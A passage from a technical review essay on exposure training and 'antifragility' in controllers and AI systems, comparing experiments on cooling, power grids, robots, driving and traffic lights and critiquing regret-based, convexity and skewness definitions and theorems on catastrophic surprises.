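A harm budget is a poor safeguard against death or permanent injury. If designers count a death as 1,000 units of harm and set the budget at 25 units per episode, the budget permits one death in every 40 episodes. Counting a death as a million units still permits one in 40,000. Even the small-scale tests that Jin recommends could kill someone. Where a death is possible, the disturbance has to stay in a simulator, or engineers have to remove whatever it could harm, as the Michigan researchers did when they surrounded a real car with virtual traffic.

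## Does exposure improve later performance?

No experiment in the seven cases meets all the conditions of the ideal comparison between two thermostats, but several meet some of them:

| Experiment | Unexposed control | Equal training | New disturbance in the test | Real system | Normal operation checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-floor cooling, Lazic and colleagues | Yes | In one of two comparisons | No | Yes | Yes |
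| Power grid, Pan and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Other cuts of a single line | No | Yes |
| Robot arm, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | Same model before fine-tuning | No | Same disturbances on new tasks | No | No |
| Driving, Mei and colleagues | Yes | Nearly | New scenes with similar dangers | No | Yes |
| NASA's F-15 | No | No | No | Yes | Ratings without a fault |
| Insulin agent, Li and colleagues | Same agent without memory | Yes | No | No | No |
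| AI agents, *PALADIN* | Training not separated from look-up | Unclear | Same faults in new tools | No | Unclear |

Only the cooling experiment used both a fair control and real equipment, but its test did not include any faults. The grid and driving experiments tested performance under harder conditions, but only in simulation.

### Where exposed systems did better and worse

Systems exposed to disturbances during training improved most reliably on those same disturbances. For example, training on a simple attack eliminated a simulated voltage controller's violations under that attack. But the robots that Shin and colleagues fine-tuned on recoveries became worse at recovering from the same kinds of error.

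The benefit often carried over to disturbances similar to those used in training. *PALADIN*'s agents kept most of their skill with unfamiliar tools, and grid agents trained against a learned opponent also coped better with random cuts. The benefit carried over poorly to disturbances of a different kind. Training on altered scenes does not seem to have helped a robot model on a later benchmark with other alterations, and a boat trained with thrusters of varying strength still missed targets when the thrusters responded late.

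One possible explanation for these results is that practice helps when the new problem needs the same correction as the old one. The boat's weak thruster and off-centre load need the same correction, but a late thruster needs a change in timing. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, engineers should choose training faults that require a variety of responses, since training on a hundred faults with the same remedy may help little more than training on one.

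Performance under normal conditions improved in the cooling, grid and driving experiments, perhaps because ordinary operation there already includes mild versions of the disturbances, such as lines out for maintenance or cars cutting in. But the heating controller trained on varied rooms did slightly worse in the original room, and Shin and colleagues' fine-tuned robots did much worse on undisturbed tasks.

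An operator who looks only at the average improvement would also miss losses such as the walking robots' weaker response to certain faults and the randomly trained grid agents' lower scores against a skilled opponent.

### The range and order of training disturbances

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* showed that training agents on one size of disturbance protects them against only a narrow range of disturbances. Training on a wider range protects against more cases but can make a policy overcautious. Performance also depends on the share of training spent on disturbances. In *RiskStage*'s small closed-loop test, driving models did best after training on a mixture of ordinary and dangerous scenes.

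The evidence on the order of training is weaker. Pan and colleagues began their attacks only after the agent could operate the grid, Mei and colleagues introduced theirs gradually, and OpenAI widened its ranges as the robot hand improved. All three reported good results, which suggests that a system should learn the basics first. But none of the seven cases includes two policies trained on the same disturbances in different orders. This would be easy to test in a simulator by giving one policy the mildest disturbances first and the other the same disturbances in random order.

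### Taleb's test for gaining from disorder

A system can benefit from training under stress and still prefer a calm world. The claim that some systems *gain* from disorder is stronger, and its best-known mathematical version concerns the shape of a response. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, compare two equal doses of something with a high dose followed by a low one:

G = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)]/2 − f(x).

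Here x is the average dose, λ is how far the uneven doses differ from it, and f is the benefit of a dose. If G is positive, the response is *convex* over that range, and uneven doses do more good than even ones. If f instead measures a harm, such as tumour growth, a negative G is desirable.

Suppose the doses are pushes to a walking robot and the benefit is the skill it gains from each push, in made-up points. The robot can receive two pushes of 100 newtons, or one of 140 and one of 60:

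| Skill gained | 60 N | 100 N | 140 N | Average of 60 and 140 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the square of the force | 3.6 | 10 | 19.6 | 11.6 | +1.6 |
| Grows in proportion to the force | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Grows with the square root of the force | 7.7 | 10 | 11.8 | 9.8 | −0.2 |

Only the first robot gains from unevenness. The total force is the same in every case, so the gain comes entirely from the variation.

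Taleb and West are interested in cancer treatment, and they cite an animal study in which weekly doses of a drug shrank tumours more than daily doses with the same total. They caution that convexity holds only within limits, and that "to do well one must first survive". If a push above 150 newtons breaks the robot's leg, pushes of 160 and 40 end its training, however steep the curve was up to that point. They therefore require a limit on the worst losses as well as a convex response. Taleb and Douady, in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), define fragility by how much worse the extreme losses become as variation increases, and use the curvature of the response to detect it.

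A system can benefit from variability without learning. A battery that charges when electricity is cheap and sells when it is expensive earns more when prices swing more widely, even if its program never changes. A controller can also learn a great deal from a fault and still perform worst on the most variable days. Evidence that exposure training works is therefore not evidence of antifragility in Taleb's sense. To test for antifragility, researchers would have to keep the average disturbance constant and change only how much it varies.

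### Regret that grows more slowly than disorder

Jin wanted a definition for systems that make one decision after another in a changing world, and based it on *dynamic regret*. This is the total cost of the system's choices minus the total cost of the best choices, where the best choice may change over time:

R = Σ cost(aₜ) − Σ cost(uₜ).

Here aₜ is what the system did at step t and uₜ is what it should have done. If a thermostat's settings cost €5 on a given day and the best settings would have cost €4, the regret for that day is €1.

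Jin then measures the variability V of the surroundings, for instance by adding up how far the best choice moves from one step to the next. A system is antifragile if

R = h(V),

where h is never negative, is strictly concave and stays below V itself. *Strictly concave* means that each additional unit of variability adds less regret than the one before. The requirement applies to surroundings that never settle down, in which the best choice may change every K steps for as long as the system runs. A smaller K is harder, and at K = 1 the system would need something close to perfect foresight.

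A system with h(V) = √V meets the definition once V is above 1. If V rises from 100 to 400, its regret rises from 10 to 20. Regret grows more slowly than disorder, but it still doubles. If V can grow without limit, regret has to keep rising under this definition, because a concave curve that turned downward would eventually fall below zero, which the definition does not allow.

Performance can improve even as regret rises, because more variation may also improve the best available result, as it does for the battery. If the best possible profit rises by €50 and regret by €10, the battery's owner is €40 better off. If the best possible profit stays the same while regret rises by €10, the owner loses €10, yet the definition counts both systems as antifragile. The definition describes a system that limits the damage from disorder, which is valuable but isn't what most people mean by gaining from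 disorder.

### When nothing can be learned from the last change

Even this weaker property is impossible in some environments. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) describes one in which a new problem begins every H steps, chosen so that nothing learned earlier helps. The learner has to find the right action by trial in each block of H steps, so its loss per block is at least proportional to √H.

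Suppose each block lasts 100 steps and adds 10 units of regret. The learner's total regret is 100 after 1,000 steps (ten blocks) and 1,000 after 10,000 steps (100 blocks). Its average regret is 0.1 per step in both cases, and would be the same after a million steps, because earlier blocks do not make later ones more familiar.

To describe milder worlds, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013), gave nature a *variation budget*, a cap on how much the costs can change over the whole run. With such a cap, the best guarantee is a regret of roughly

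V^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

where T is the number of steps. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) shows that a learner can achieve this rate without knowing the budget in advance.

Jin doesn't count a learner with this regret formula as antifragile. Jin's definition concerns surroundings that keep changing, so V grows as the run gets longer, and regret then grows in direct proportion to disorder. Leaving out constants, if V is always 0.8% of T, regret is 200 after 1,000 steps and 200,000 after a million, or 0.2 per step both times. Regret grows more slowly than disorder when the run length is fixed. Over 1,000 steps, raising V from 1 to 8 only doubles regret, from 100 to 200.

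The obstacle remains even when the learner finds out, after every step, the loss that each possible action would have produced. For this setting, *A closer look at temporal variability in dynamic online learning* (Campolongo and Orabona, 2021) gives a simple strategy that guarantees regret proportional to V, and proves that no strategy can guarantee a better rate in the worst case.

Jin accepts these results but replies that they assume a world with no useful pattern. Real surroundings obey physical laws, and they often switch among a few hidden conditions that recur. Suppose the blocks in the example come from only three problems, and the learner can recognise each one immediately. It accumulates 10 units of regret learning each problem, 30 in all, and its regret then stops growing however often the problems alternate. This is a good reason to give a controller a memory. Other kinds of structure,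 such as smooth or predictable changes, could also help.

The reply works best for disturbances that recur and worst for the unprecedented ones that motivate the proposal. Jin warns that assuming smooth or predictable change may exclude surprises from the model, and that methods based on a fixed set of hidden conditions fall short when new ones keep appearing. In the example, the learner loses another 10 units on a fourth problem, just as it would with no experience. Experience with the first three problems would help only if they had something in common with the fourth, which is an empirical question that theorems about learning can't settle.

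### Regret that falls over time

Jin and Lee later changed the definition. They measure the gap Δ(t) between the system's performance in round t and that of the best policy, and average it over all the rounds so far:

R(T) = (1/T) × [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)].

A round ends when the people responsible for the system update their beliefs about the world, for example after discovering a new kind of attack. The system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows, and fragile if R(T) rises.

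This criterion matches the intuition that a system should become safer with age, but ordinary learning also meets it. Suppose a thermostat learns in a house with no disturbances, and its gap shrinks from 8 to 4, then to 2, then to 1. Its average gap falls from 8 to 6, then to 4.7, then to 3.8, so the thermostat counts as antifragile. The formula contains no measure of disorder, so it can't show that disorder caused the improvement.

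An average can also keep falling while the system deteriorates. If the gaps are 8, 2, 3 and 4, the average falls from 8 to 5, 4.3 and 4.25, even though the gap has doubled since the second round. Tracking the most recent gaps instead would fix this. The gap also depends on the choice of best policy, which Jin and Lee allow to be either the best in the real world or the best that people could build with their current knowledge. With the second choice, the gap might shrink because the standard has dropped.

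Software and safety researchers reached a related definition at a 2024 seminar. Their report, *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* by Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, describes antifragility as a system's ability to improve its own resilience while it runs. One working group proposed measuring how quickly and completely a system recovers from disturbances in two successive periods and comparing the results. The group informally calls this the "first derivative of resilience". Each period must contain enough disturbances for the comparison to be meaningful.

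By this measure, a web service that takes 60 minutes to recover from a fault one month and 50 the next is antifragile. A service that takes one minute in both months is not, though most customers would prefer it. The seminar's report acknowledges that an antifragile system isn't necessarily resilient.

The word *own* also excludes NASA's flight controller and Netflix's services, unless the engineers who improved them count as part of the system, as they do in Jin and Lee's version. The insulin agent that reviewed its notes each day comes closer to qualifying, but its experiment measured blood glucose rather than recovery from comparable faults.

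None of these definitions includes a comparison with an otherwise identical system that was not exposed to disorder, so neither a falling average nor a faster recovery can show that the exposure caused a system to improve.

### Traffic lights and growing disruption

The most direct attempt to build an antifragile controller and measure the result comes from road traffic. When too many cars enter a city centre, they block one another and fewer of them complete their trips. *Perimeter control* uses traffic lights around the centre to hold some cars outside. *Antifragile perimeter control* (Sun, Makridis and colleagues, 2024) simulated a city with an inner and an outer region. Every three minutes, a controller set the share of waiting traffic that could cross the boundary.

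The new controller was based on an existing reinforcement-learning controller, with two main changes. Instead of relying on demand figures, it observed how fast the number of cars was changing and whether that change was speeding up. It also earned extra reward for slowing the build-up of traffic before the centre reached its most productive level, which left spare capacity for unexpected disturbances. It received a small penalty for changing the lights abruptly.

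Both controllers first trained on 50 three-hour rounds of normal traffic. Over the next 25 rounds, the disruption grew steadily, up to 12,000 extra cars (about a third of normal demand) or a loss of up to 30% of the centre's capacity. In each of these 25 rounds, Sun and colleagues tested the controllers before letting them learn from the disruption, so each test was slightly harder than anything the controllers had trained on. They repeated the whole sequence 25 times. In a second version, they multiplied each disruption by a random factor that averaged 1, which made the increase irregular.

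The table shows how much less time cars spent on the road under the new controller than under the original one. It also gives the *skewness* of the total time across the disrupted rounds, a measure Sun and colleagues use for fragility. Positive values indicate fragility, negative values indicate antifragility, and zero is neutral.

| Disruption | Average saving | Saving at the end | Skewness, new controller | Skewness, original controller |
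|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cars, steady increase | 10.7% | 27.6% | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| More cars, irregular increase | 11.9% | 22.6% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Less capacity, steady increase | 18.5% | 41.9% | 0.54 | About 1 |
| Less capacity, irregular increase | 15.3% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The new controller was clearly better, and with a steady increase its final lead was much larger than its average lead. It also beat conventional controllers that plan ahead using a traffic model. In another simulation, based on detector data from Zurich and with surges of up to 24.5% above the previous year's average traffic, it again had the lowest skewness.

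However, every skewness in the table is positive, so both controllers were fragile by the paper's measure. Sun and colleagues claim only that theirs is relatively more antifragile. They argue that road networks are fragile by nature and that a fully antifragile controller may be impossible to build.

Even a negative skewness would not have meant that traffic improved under disruption. Suppose five growing disruptions cause delays of 1, 9, 13, 15 and 16 minutes. The skewness is about −0.9, which counts as antifragile, yet each delay is longer than the last. If the delays are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, the skewness is about +0.9. Skewness measures whether damage accelerates, and it can mislead when a system collapses. Once the simulated city was gridlocked, further disruption added time at a steady rate, and the original controller's skewness levelled off or fell.

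The irregular version of the experiment is close to a test of Taleb's definition, because the random factors added variation while leaving the average disruption about the same. A controller that gained from disorder should have done better. With more cars on the road, both learned controllers did slightly worse, and the new one's skewness rose from 0.43 to 0.61.

The experiment also can't show what exposure contributed, because both controllers went through the same disruptions. Their results differ because of their design, probably mostly because of the new inputs. When Sun and colleagues removed the extra reward for leaving spare room, total time under the greatest loss of capacity rose by about 3%, a small part of the 41.9% lead.

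Learning during the disruptions may have mattered, since total time under the greatest surge of cars more than doubled when the learning rate was cut to a quarter of its usual value. But a slower learner also learns less from the 50 normal rounds, so it may have been worse before the disruptions began. Sun and colleagues could easily add a better control by freezing a copy of the controller after round 50 and running it through the same 25 disruptions. Any advantage of the learning copy over the frozen one would be the benefit of exposure.

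### Are catastrophic surprises inevitable?

Jin and Lee argue for constant exposure partly because, they claim, catastrophic surprises are inevitable in any sufficiently complex AI system. They support this claim with theorems about a system that underestimates how likely or harmful some outcomes are and acts on those estimates.

Suppose plan A always earns 10 points, while plan B earns 12 points 99% of the time and loses 1,000 points the other 1%, for an average of about 1.9. A system that assigns that loss zero probability will value plan B at 12 points and choose it. It will then earn about 8 points less on average than it would with plan A, and will eventually lose 1,000 points at once.

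Their central theorem states that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, "one can construct" a distorted picture that leads to a catastrophically bad choice. This establishes that a harmful misperception is possible, but not that a particular system has one. A system that put the chance of disaster at 0.5% instead of 1% would also be wrong, but it would value plan B at about 7 and correctly choose plan A. Taken literally, the theorem is also too strong, because in an environment where every action has the same result, no misperception can lead to a bad choice.

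It builds on a more modest result. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) proves that with three states and two steps, there is some environment in which the best policy in the distorted picture differs from the best policy in reality. The proof does not show that this difference is catastrophic or that it occurs in every environment.

Jin and Lee also give a formula for the size of the loss:

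loss ≥ c − (δ + ε).

Here c is how badly the system misjudges its chosen plan, δ is how much better that plan looks than the truly best one, and ε is how badly it misjudges the best one. In the example, c is about 10.1, δ is 2 and ε is 0, which gives the loss of about 8 points. The formula is correct, but it requires c to be larger than δ and ε together, so it assumes the system has already made a serious misjudgement and can't show that every system will make one.

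One of their informal arguments is that researchers disagree about extreme risks, so at least one side must be wrong, but the designers of a given system may not be on that side. The history of attacks on AI systems is more persuasive. Researchers have repeatedly found kinds of attack that the field had considered unlikely or impractical, and users keep finding new ways around the safeguards of language models. Further surprises are therefore very likely in systems that face inventive opponents, and planning for them is sensible even without a proof.

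Exposure training may be poor preparation if the training environment is inaccurate. Lee and colleagues show in theory that more experience makes a system's estimates converge on its distorted picture of the world. Experience cannot reduce the error below a certain limit, but that limit falls to zero as the distortion is corrected. A simulator is one such distorted picture, and a policy can practise in it for 10,000 simulated years without encountering something its designers left out, such as the boat's thruster lag.
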